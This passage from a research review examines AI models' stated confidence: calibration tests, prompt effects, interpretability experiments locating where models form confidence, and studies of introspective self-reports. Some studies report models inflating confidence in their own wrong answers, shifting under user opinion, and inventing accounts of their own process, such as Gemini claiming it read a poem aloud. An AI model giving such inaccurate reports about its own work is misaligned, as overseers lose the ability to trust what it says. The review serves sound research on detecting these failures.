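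Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, added a control that gave no usable advice because the second prompt replaced the adviser's answer with "xx". In half of the conditions, the prompt also hid the model's first answer. How often the model changed its answer with both hidden gave a baseline for random variation and sensitivity to wording. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed 32.5% of its answers when it could not see the first one and 13.1% when it could. They measured confidence from token probabilities, so their results do not show how confidence stated as a number behaves.

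User opinions can also affect calibration. In *AssertBench* (2025), calibration error was generally lowest when the user agreed with a claim and highest when the user disagreed. The gap between the best and worst conditions was nearly 68 percentage points for o3-mini, but only 15 for the Anthropic models.

But a suggestion can also make uncertainty estimates look better. Sicilia and colleagues added users' suggestions to a task about forecasting conversations and fitted a separate rescaling to each condition. After rescaling, the Brier score based on stated confidence usually improved. The improvement was 0.123 when every suggestion was right and 0.076 when every one was wrong, but only 0.015 to 0.022 when suggestions were mixed.

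A likely reason is that the suggestions changed the answers. Wrong suggestions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 45 points, and a Brier score can look good just because nearly all the answers are wrong. Tests with user suggestions should therefore also report accuracy and AUROC, and include both right and wrong suggestions.

### Whether asking for the signal damages the answer

To find out whether a tag makes answers worse, a study has to compare answers to the same questions with and without it. Zhang and colleagues removed the confidence request from their prompts and found no change in accuracy. For a correction field, the study should also count separately how many answers it corrects and how many it makes wrong.

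In the study of seven small models, one confidence prompt seemed to severely reduce accuracy. When the prompt offered ten confidence categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", accuracy fell below 5% in five of the models (six, according to the abstract). Those five had scored between 59% and 76% with the percentage prompt.

As printed, the single prompt asked each model to classify its confidence in "the answer above" but did not ask it to answer the question, so many of the small models may have rated an answer they had never given. The categories themselves are probably not to blame. The prompt's wording closely matches one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), where the model sees its own earlier answer before rating it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also asked for the category in a separate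 call, after the answer.

Cacioli suggests other possible causes, including the wording of the categories and an instruction not to reason. No category frame can pass if the model stops answering the question. Showing each model its finished answer and then asking for a category would keep the request from changing the answer, but would require a second call.

### Whether the signal improves decisions

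The last test is whether people or software make better decisions with the signal than without it. For example, they could keep only the answers with the highest confidence. On the two-option questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 92.9% of the time overall and 96.9% on the half of its answers with the highest confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved only from 94.7% to 95.0%, which would hardly justify discarding half of its answers.

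Confidence ratings can also be used to weight votes among a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 nano for 16 answers to each prompt. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. When they weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, accuracy was 78.3%. However, the simple vote used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the answers may have differed. Counting the same 16 answers with and without their weights would isolate the effect of the weights. Shuffling the weights among the answers would be a further check.

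A model's actions can also change while its stated probability stays the same. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested 12 models on questions with unpredictable outcomes. Panels of invented indicators led the models to commit to an answer about as often as panels of real ones did, but the models' stated beliefs barely changed. A safeguard based only on those beliefs would have missed the change in behaviour.

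When a person makes the final decision, the test should include that person. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise number too much, even if it is well calibrated on average.

### A minimal study

Suppose a team wants to use confidence tags to choose which answers a reviewer checks, and the reviewer has time for one in five. A small study could test the tags as follows.

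1. **Fix the outcome.** The team writes down, before collecting the test data, that it will count how many errors the reviewer finds among the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence. It also fixes a rule for ties, such as choosing at random, because many answers may have the same tag.
2. **Hold back questions.** The team writes and adjusts the frames on one set of questions, then runs the final versions once on 1,000 new ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, these will contain about 200 errors, enough for the validity screen. Graders mark the answers without seeing the tags.
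3. **Run the controls.** Every question goes to the model in separate conversations with no tag, with a plain tag, with the guided frame and with a control frame that mentions doubt equally often. A reworded guided frame tests whether the result depends on one set of words.
4. **Compare with simple alternatives.** A random 200 answers would contain about 40 errors. The team also selects the 200 longest answers, or uses whichever simple predictor worked best on the first set of questions.
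5. **Check for damage.** The team compares accuracy with and without the tag and decides beforehand how large a loss it would accept.

The damage check needs many questions. Suppose the team tests 1,000 questions and, compared with the prompt that has no tag, the guided frame turns 35 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by one point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.5. The team could rule out a loss of three points but not a loss of two.

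A reasonable rule would be to adopt the guided frame only if it finds more errors than both the control frame and the best simple predictor, the confidence interval for each difference is above zero, and the possible loss of accuracy stays within the limit. The plan should also specify how many readable tags are needed and how the team will treat missing ones.

The result applies to the model version, frame and kind of question in the test. Before using the tags for another task, the team would need to test them on new held-out questions from that task, with the same cut-off and decision rule. It should also repeat the test when the provider updates the model, since an update can change both the answers and their reported confidence.

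## How models compute the confidence they state

Even when the confidence a model states in a tag tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the number doesn't show how the model produced it. Researchers study this by reading and changing the activations of open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect.

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for that token, called its activation. A mechanism called attention lets these updates use the activations of earlier tokens but not later ones. An experimenter can therefore pick one token and one layer and test what the activation there contributes to the stated confidence.

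### Four tools

A probe reads information from activations. Suppose we record the activation at the end of each of 3,000 trivia answers, and fit a formula that predicts whether the answer was right:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of fitted weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the formula works on new answers, the activation contains information about correctness, though the model may never use it.

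Steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. To get a confidence direction, we average the activations from high-confidence answers and subtract the average of those from low-confidence answers. If adding $v$ raises the stated confidence, the direction can influence it. But the model might not normally use that direction, and a large $\alpha$ can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to confidence.

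Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, we could scramble the word "Canberra" in the input so that the model's confidence in its answer falls sharply, then restore the original activation at one token. If the confidence returns, that activation was enough to restore it, although other tokens may carry the same information.

Ablation removes what an activation contributes, usually by replacing it with its average over many questions. If the stated confidence then changes, the model was relying on that activation. If it doesn't, the activation may be irrelevant, or the model may have the same information elsewhere.

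### When the model forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used all four tools to test whether a model computes its confidence only when prompted to state it or earlier, while processing the answer. They also used the tools to test whether stated confidence is just a readout of the answer's token probabilities.

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, mainly studied the company's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Gemma first answered trivia questions. A second prompt showed it each question with Gemma's answer and asked for one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly. Its confidence had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so the researchers had a moderately useful signal to trace.

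The second prompt looked roughly like this, with the two most important tokens marked:

```
Question: [question]
Answer: [answer] (1: the line break after the answer)
[instructions and a list of ten confidence classes]
Confidence: (2: the final colon)
```

The activation at the line break cannot depend on the later request for confidence, because attention only reaches backwards. If the model computed its confidence only when asked, there should be no confidence signal at the line break to change. The main control was the token immediately after the line break.

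| Experiment | Line break after the answer | Next token (control) | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest in layers 21–25 | No effect | Strongest in layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Partial recovery, peak at layer 25 | No recovery | Almost full recovery, after layer 30 |
| Ablation | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | No effect | Partial disruption, after layer 30 |
| Swaps | Shift towards the donor, peak at layer 26 | No effect | Similar shift, in later layers |

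To steer the model, Kumaran and colleagues built the confidence direction from 25 answers with the highest confidence and 25 with the lowest. All 50 were correct, so the direction could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. Stated confidence rose when they added the direction at the line break and fell when they subtracted it.

The patching experiment replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. In 200 trials that had started with high confidence, this lowered the stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the loss, compared with −1.4% at the control token. For example, if the confidence had fallen from 85% to 5%, this recovery would bring it back to about 24%. Recovery was almost full at the final colon, but that result is less informative because the model computes its next token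 directly from that position.

The researchers swapped activations between trials to test whether the activation at the line break encodes the model's confidence or only the content of its answer. They matched the trials by length and left the question and answer unchanged. Inserting the activation from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar confidence had much less effect. Content alone would not explain why the direction of the change depended on the confidence of the trial that supplied the activation.

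### How the information reaches the number

Next, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens. Blocking it from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control block did. The model therefore doesn't compute its confidence at the colon by attending directly to the answer.

Blocking the colon's access to the line break also had no effect, at least with the full prompt. More than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the two and could pass the information along, so the researchers tried a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With that prompt, the same block changed about 21% of the ratings, and the effect peaked in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, with a peak in layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer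 to the line break and then to the colon.

However, the line break is not the only token that carries information from the answer to the rating. With the full prompt, hiding the answer from all later tokens changed 70% of the ratings, but 40% still changed when only the line break could attend to the answer. Some tokens in the instructions evidently attend to the answer directly. Because they come after the request has begun, part of the evaluation may still happen on demand. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval of a stored evaluation as the main mechanism in their experiments, but not the only one.

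They also say that the evaluation forms automatically while the model writes its answer. The evidence for this is less direct, because the experiments measured activations while the model read an answer back. They argue that the activations would be the same in both cases, but that holds only if the text before the answer is the same. In the run that produced the answers, the confidence instructions came first, whereas in the later prompt Gemma first read that it would see an answer it had given before. The experiments support the claim that the evaluation precedes the request, but not necessarily that it occurs whenever the model answers a question.

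The line break also mattered in tests with a 0–100 scale, with maths problems and MMLU questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swaps worked, but ablating the line break had no effect. Probes found similar information in the model's reasoning, especially near the end, and this information probably served as a backup. Gemma was told not to reason in the main experiments, and the study covered only three models, so the mechanism could differ in larger reasoning systems.

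### More than token probability, but not more accurate

Kumaran and colleagues calculated six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the lowest. Together these explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding the activation at the line break explained a further 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than the probability of the answer's wording, and the model could in principle state low confidence in an answer that it wrote with high probability.

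But average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71), though on a smaller sample, so a separate evaluation isn't necessarily a better one. The extra 38% also measures how well activations predict what Gemma will write, including any systematic overconfidence.

The study also shows why a probe alone can mislead. Probes could decode confidence and correctness from the control token after the line break, but steering, patching and ablation at that token didn't change the rating.

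### Confidence and the decision not to answer

A companion study from March 2026, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether internal confidence also affects what a model does. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When the same questions included a fifth option, to abstain, it abstained 56.6% of the time and got 69.1% of the rest right. Confidence calculated from the first round's token probabilities predicted abstention much better than question difficulty or wording did.

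The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence at the last token before its answer. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate rose to 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The researchers built the direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred a real option over abstaining with questions where it had only a weak preference. Adding the direction could therefore simply make option 5 less likely. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure confidence as the gap between the best real option and option 5. Since the model picks the option with the highest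 probability, that gap largely determines whether it abstains.

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, steering, patching or ablating activations at the position just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. This is compatible with the abstention result because the model produces the two outputs at different positions. In the abstention test, "5" is one of the possible next tokens, and the model computes its probability directly from the activation just before the answer, so changing that activation can immediately alter the decision. The model states its confidence rating after the answer is in the text, and the evaluation at the line break draws on that answer.

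Another difference between the tasks is that the model can compare the four options in a multiple-choice prompt before it answers, whereas an open trivia question gives it no answer to evaluate yet. Probes just before the answer explained up to 39% of the variation in stated confidence on the multiple-choice questions, but only about 20% on the trivia questions, compared with about 75% at the line break.

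In all four models that the abstention study analysed, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A signal can therefore help predict a model's decisions without being an especially accurate guide to whether its answers are right. A LessWrong post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, describes a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has separate representations of whether a question has an answer and of its own tendency to abstain.

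Telling a model when to abstain is also imprecise. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold. According to their fitted model, when GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even at a threshold of about 46%.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

If activations contain a usable signal, a probe should be able to outperform the confidence the model states. Cacioli compared the two on the same 1,000 trivia questions, using Gemma 3 4B before any extra training.

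| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Token probabilities at the start of the output | 0.701 |
| Weakest of six probes (first layer) | 0.619 |
| Main probe (last layer) | 0.805 |
| Best of six probes (middle layer) | 0.837 |

All six probes outperformed the model's stated confidence, but they had an advantage. Cacioli fitted them to 2,000 other questions with known answers, while the model received only a short prompt. Cacioli later trained the model on those questions, which raised the score of its stated confidence to 0.774 and closed most of the gap to the main probe. The training also changed the model's answers, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that much of the gap came from how the model turned its internal information into a number.

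### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) explain the gap geometrically. They studied models from three open-weight families (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). In one prompt they asked a model only to solve a problem, and in another they asked only how confident it was that it could solve the problem.

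Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to the activations from the solving prompt to predict how often the model would get the problem right in 50 attempts. In Qwen, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. A second probe predicted stated confidence from the activations under the rating prompt. The two sets of weights were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 is a right angle). They conclude that the models encode how likely they are to be right but do not use this information when they state their confidence.

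The low cosine is weaker evidence that accuracy and confidence are separate than it may seem, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, and these two also came from different prompts. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions and found them about as far apart as random groups. But when they defined the directions by comparing average activations, the cosine under the rating prompt reached 0.26, so how separate accuracy and confidence appear depends partly on the method.

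When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions fell to −0.63, meaning they pointed largely opposite ways. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". However, their printed prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, so the reversal had already occurred before the model wrote any reasoning. The result is a reason to test asking for confidence in a separate call, but it isn't evidence that written reasoning makes the rating less accurate.

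They then used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each problem and steered the stated confidence towards it. On a set of maths problems, this reduced calibration error from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. This confirms that steering can control the stated confidence and that the probe supplies good targets, but it doesn't mean that the models learned to report their own accuracy. A program with access to the activations could skip the steering and show the user the probe's estimate.

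### Components that raise the number

A model could also have a useful internal estimate but bias the number it writes towards high confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such a bias in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

Researchers took a model's wrong answers and replaced each with the correct one before asking for its confidence. In some cases, this sharply lowered the model's preference for high confidence numbers, meaning it favoured its own wrong answer over the correct one. The researchers used these cases to trace which parts of the model caused the difference. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, preserved most of the effect, while removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it.

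In both models, the components that mattered most were in the middle and later layers. Some early components of Llama also ranked highly, but ablating them one at a time had no effect. Zhao and colleagues think these components only pass the signal on. A high importance score therefore doesn't show that ablating a component will have an effect.

A control experiment used other substitutes for the wrong answer. When Qwen had called Henry Feilden an architect, the substitutes were "politician" (correct), "political leader" (the same meaning), "priest" (plausible but wrong) and "board game" (irrelevant). All four kinds lowered the preference for high confidence by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 on the study's scale. The components therefore responded to the loss of the model's own answer, regardless of whether the replacement was correct. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding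 that models rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own.

A constant push could produce saturation even if the internal estimate varied a lot. Suppose that $z$ is the internal estimate and the model states

$$c = 0.9 + 0.1z.$$

In a hypothetical example, a model might convert internal estimates of 30%, 50% and 70% to 93%, 95% and 97%, then round to the nearest multiple of five and write 95% each time. No later adjustment of the written number could recover the difference between the three cases, although a probe could still detect it. Nobody has measured such a rule in a model.

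Suppressing the ten highest-ranked components improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best steering strength cut Qwen's calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. The error fell less on MMLU, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the error also fell substantially on two sets of factual questions.

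However, increasing the steering strength from moderate to strong for Llama on PopQA lowered the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that the stronger steering also removed some useful variation in the stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, so we cannot tell from their results whether the corrected numbers were better at identifying errors. In their comparisons, a standard rescaling of the stated numbers calibrated them better than steering did, so steering is more useful as evidence about the cause of overconfidence than as a way to fix it.

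A model might store an evaluation of its answer just after giving it, as Gemma 3 27B does, and later components might inflate the confidence it states. No study described here traces both steps in the same model. The evaluation could also be biased before later components act on it.

### Traces of contradiction and impossibility

A model might similarly write "none" in a contradiction tag even though its activations distinguish a contradictory statement from a sound one. Lee tested this in *When Language Describes the Impossible* (August 2026), using Gemma 3 4B and 85 statements from 17 families. Each family contained a puzzling statement, three rewordings of it and a coherent statement on the same topic. For example, one family included a statement about an object that is entirely red and not red at the same time, and a coherent one about an object that is red on one side only.

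The model had to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It chose the right label for 55.3% of them and called 58 of the 85 paradoxes, including half of the direct contradictions. Even when Lee counted only whether it distinguished coherent statements from the rest, its balanced accuracy was 0.67. (This measure averages the accuracy on the two groups, so guessing gives 0.5.)

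A probe trained on the activations just before the label scored 0.79 at layer 18 of 34. Lee always tested the probe on families excluded from its training data. Similar classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements scored between 0.49 and 0.54. The activations therefore separated coherent from incoherent statements somewhat better than the model's labels did.

The small number of families limits the evidence. Every coherent statement was a control that Lee wrote to go with a puzzle, so the probe may have detected some other difference between puzzles and controls. Lee also didn't steer or ablate the activations, so it is unclear whether the model uses this information when it chooses a label.

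The experiment also cannot show whether falsehood and impossibility leave different traces, because it didn't include coherent but false statements, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a related comparison of commonplace, improbable and impossible sentences in models including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. That design can help separate impossible events from unlikely ones, but an unlikely event isn't necessarily false.

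A direct test of whether models represent impossibility separately from falsehood would need closely matched statements, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and "Canberra is and is not the capital of Australia". If researchers found separate directions for falsehood and impossibility using probes, and these held on new topics, they could steer along each one. Steering along the impossibility direction should change how often the model uses the contradiction tag without making it more likely to call ordinary false statements contradictory.

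## What outputs can show and what requires looking inside the model

People may need to look inside a model to judge its confidence tags, depending on what they want to claim. Using the tags to choose which answers to check first requires much less evidence than claiming that the model is reporting its own doubt.

### Four claims about a tag

| Claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would refute it |
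|---|---|---|
| The tag predicts errors | On new questions with graded answers, right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones | AUROC stays near 0.5 in a sample large enough to reveal a useful difference |
| The tag changes later output | An experimenter changes only the tag, and the model continues differently | The continuations are the same whatever the tag says |
| An internal state about the answer causes the tag | Changing that state while the text stays the same moves the tag as expected, and unrelated changes of similar strength don't | The tag doesn't respond to the state, even after researchers rule out backup copies of the information |
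| The tag is an introspective report | The tag has such a cause and is accurate, its information doesn't come from text the model has already written, and an outside reader can't do as well | An outside reader with no more computation rates the answers just as accurately, or the tag doesn't follow the state it describes |

Inputs and outputs can settle whether a tag predicts errors, because the test needs only tags and graded answers. They can also settle whether a tag changes later output. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$, a tag $c$ and later text $z$, the claim is that

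$$P(z \mid x, y, \mathrm{do}(c = 10\%)) \neq P(z \mid x, y, \mathrm{do}(c = 95\%)),$$

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the value instead of letting the model write it. Theron's inserted tags passed this test although they reported nothing about the model.

The claim about an internal cause has the same form, but the experimenter has to set an internal state $s$:

$$P(c \mid x, y, \mathrm{do}(s = s_1)) \neq P(c \mid x, y, \mathrm{do}(s = s_0)).$$

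Prompts alone can't change $s$ while $x$ and $y$ stay fixed, because with fixed weights the same text produces the same activations. Changing $s$ through the text means changing $x$ or $y$, and the new text might then affect the tag in ways that don't involve $s$.

A model may explain that it is unsure because it only dimly remembers a date. That explanation comes from the same process as the model's confidence number, so it needs the same evidence, however fluent it is.

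### The case for prompting as a science

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a position paper by Holtzman and Tan at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, argues that experiments with prompts deserve more respect. It compares a language model to a new kind of organism, trained rather than programmed, and calls prompting the behavioural science of that organism. Researchers made many of the field's main discoveries by trying prompts and observing the results. For example, they found that models can pick up a task from a few examples and that asking for step-by-step reasoning improves answers.

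Holtzman and Tan use three levels of analysis from David Marr, who studied vision. The computational level concerns what a system does and why. The algorithmic level concerns its representations and processes, and the implementational level concerns how the system physically carries them out. Holtzman and Tan think prompting works best at the computational level, research on internals works best at the implementational level, and the two meet at the algorithmic level.

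One example is a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, much better than other shifts. Prompts alone revealed this pattern, and it suggests that the ability came from examples in the training text. But researchers had to analyse the internals of small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, to discover that the networks turn addition into rotation around a circle.

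The computational question about a confidence tag is which errors it distinguishes from correct answers. The algorithmic question is whether the model evaluates an answer before anyone asks for its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues had to change the model's activations to investigate this. The implementational question is which tokens and layers carry that evaluation.

Holtzman and Tan point out that changing a model's input and changing its internals are both causal interventions. However, an experiment on the input can show that a new prompt lowers confidence without showing which internal state lowered it.

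Critics object that researchers can keep trying prompts until one scores well. One reply is that a model can't answer anything without a prompt, so a better prompt reveals what the whole system can do. This is a good reply when the goal is to predict errors, as long as the final score comes from questions that weren't used to choose the prompt. It doesn't establish what causes the tags inside the model, because a reworded prompt might improve them by making the model rely on a different cue, such as the topic.

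They acknowledge that researchers can confuse their own understanding of words with the model's. Researchers could easily make this mistake with "confidence". They also complain that work on internals has mostly confirmed hypotheses researchers already had. Even if that is true, a claim about an internal cause requires testing such hypotheses.

### Different mechanisms behind the same outputs

Very different systems can behave alike, so *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) treats good output as only part of the evidence that a system has a cognitive ability. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) raises the same problem for models that reproduce the results of psychology experiments, since they may not solve the tasks the way people do.

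Suppose Model F bases its stated confidence on an evaluation of each answer, while Model G bases it only on the topic. In a test with easy history questions and hard chemistry questions, both write 90% for history and 60% for chemistry. An easy chemistry question, such as the symbol for oxygen, would distinguish them, because Model F would write a high number and Model G would still write 60%.

Better behavioural tests can thus rule out particular rival explanations, but a Model G with a longer list of cues would pass this test too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, defines behavioural analysis as studying input and output pairs from a finite test set. Two models can give the same outputs on that whole set and differ on other inputs. Even if they agreed on every input, that would not show how each one computes its answers.

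A reviewer can still use Model G's tags on the kinds of questions in the test. The mechanism matters when the questions change, because the tags will then fail wherever the topic is a poor guide to difficulty.

### Activations can mislead too

A probe can find information that the model doesn't seem to use, as Kumaran and colleagues' control token showed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a more targeted ablation that removes the information a probe has found. Earlier work with this method found that a probe's accuracy did not necessarily indicate how much the information mattered for the task. The result is hard to interpret unless the removal is complete and leaves unrelated information intact.

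*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probe accuracy was a poor guide to causal effect in image models that count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the objects' tokens, but those tokens had no causal effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the tokens influenced the answer although probes could read the count only weakly, so a search that relied on probes would have picked the wrong layers.

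Interventions have a different weakness because they may reveal only one of several pathways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) kept a task the same but changed surface features, such as the number of people in a sentence. For some pairs of variants, the components that explained the model's behaviour on one did not explain it on the other. This happened in all three models on one language task, but not on arithmetic.

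In the same way, a mechanism that produces confidence tags after short trivia answers may not explain the tags on long proofs.

### The causal requirement for introspection

Every token a model writes has an internal cause, so an internal cause alone does not make a report introspective. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a model's report about itself introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This deliberately modest definition does not require consciousness.

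In one of Comșa and Shanahan's two examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process. It claimed, among other things, to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They conclude that the description most likely imitated how people talk about writing, and they do not count it as introspection.

In their other example, Gemini 1.0 Pro estimated its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, the temperature $T$ turns the scores into probabilities as follows:

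$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The lower $T$ is, the more probability goes to the highest-scoring tokens. The model computes its scores before they are divided by $T$, so $T$ can affect later activations only through the tokens already chosen.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as minimal introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the report. They offered these as examples and did not measure how often such reports are right.

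*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person correctly says they have a fever, the report is accurate and has the kind of cause the definition requires, but nobody would call it introspection. The paper proposes that introspection must be more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

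In tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when told to write a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged other models' temperatures, and accuracy was no better than chance in either case.

This is good evidence against the temperature example, but we can infer little from it about introspection on other states. Temperature acts outside the network, so the models had no private information to draw on. Confidence may be different, because activations can carry an evaluation of the answer.

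The same comparison could test a confidence tag. A second model, given the same question and answer and no more computation than the first, would also rate the answer. If its ratings were as accurate as the first model's tags, the tags would not qualify as introspection under the stricter definition, though they could still have an internal cause.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

An experimenter can test the causal link directly by creating an internal state and checking whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. The study requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, without that influence passing through text the model has already written. The model must also register the state internally before reporting it. Otherwise, a model pushed towards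 the word "love" might say it is thinking about love without having recognised anything.

Lindsey recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked it about a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a steering direction for that concept. Lindsey then steered the model along this direction while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

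When the concept was inserted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20% of trials. When nothing was inserted, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. In the successful cases, Opus 4.1 first said it had noticed something and only then mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the insertion from its own words.

Inserting a concept might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey therefore asked unrelated questions to which the normal answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Another version of the prompt let the model talk about any concept even if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%, so the model probably didn't report detections just because doing so let it mention the concept.

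The prompt affected the results, and a control frame can reveal this kind of priming. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey had inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations before the forced word, the model often accepted the word as intended. Inserting the concept after the word did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, though it invented the reasons it gave for choosing the word.

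These results are good evidence that some reports depend on internal states in a way that readers can't see from the text. Lindsey acknowledges that they don't directly establish that the model had registered its own state. The states were also artificial, and Opus 4.1 failed to report them about four times in five.

Later studies have mostly narrowed the finding. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) conclude in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that the effect does not depend on the content of the inserted concept. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), researchers steered models towards pain and kept the steering on while the models reported their state. One 7-billion-parameter model named pain in 2.2% of its reports, while an unsteered model that read the steered model's answers as someone else's writing recognised pain in 79% of trials.

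### Asking models whether their computation changed

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters the simpler question of whether their computation had changed. Ferrara altered the models' activations in some runs but not in others, called sham runs, so a model that always says yes scores no better than chance.

Two further controls tested what a correct report would show. The first made random changes to the activations to check whether a model noticed the particular alteration or just some disturbance. The random change should disturb the output as much as the real one, but Ferrara achieved this only for Qwen2.5-7B. In the second control, an unaltered copy of the model answered from the visible text alone.

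None of the eight models reliably distinguished altered runs from sham runs. The largest experiment had 11,216 pairs of runs from two models and gave an overall AUROC of 0.5007. A statistical test put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the model's yes-or-no report | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Probe accuracy at the altered layer | 95.8% | 75.0% |
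| Probe accuracy at the later layers tested | 100% | 100% |

Each probe accuracy comes from 48 test examples, so a probe that scored 100% could still make mistakes on other examples. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations. When tested on alterations it had not seen in training, the copy correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so the method can detect accurate reports.

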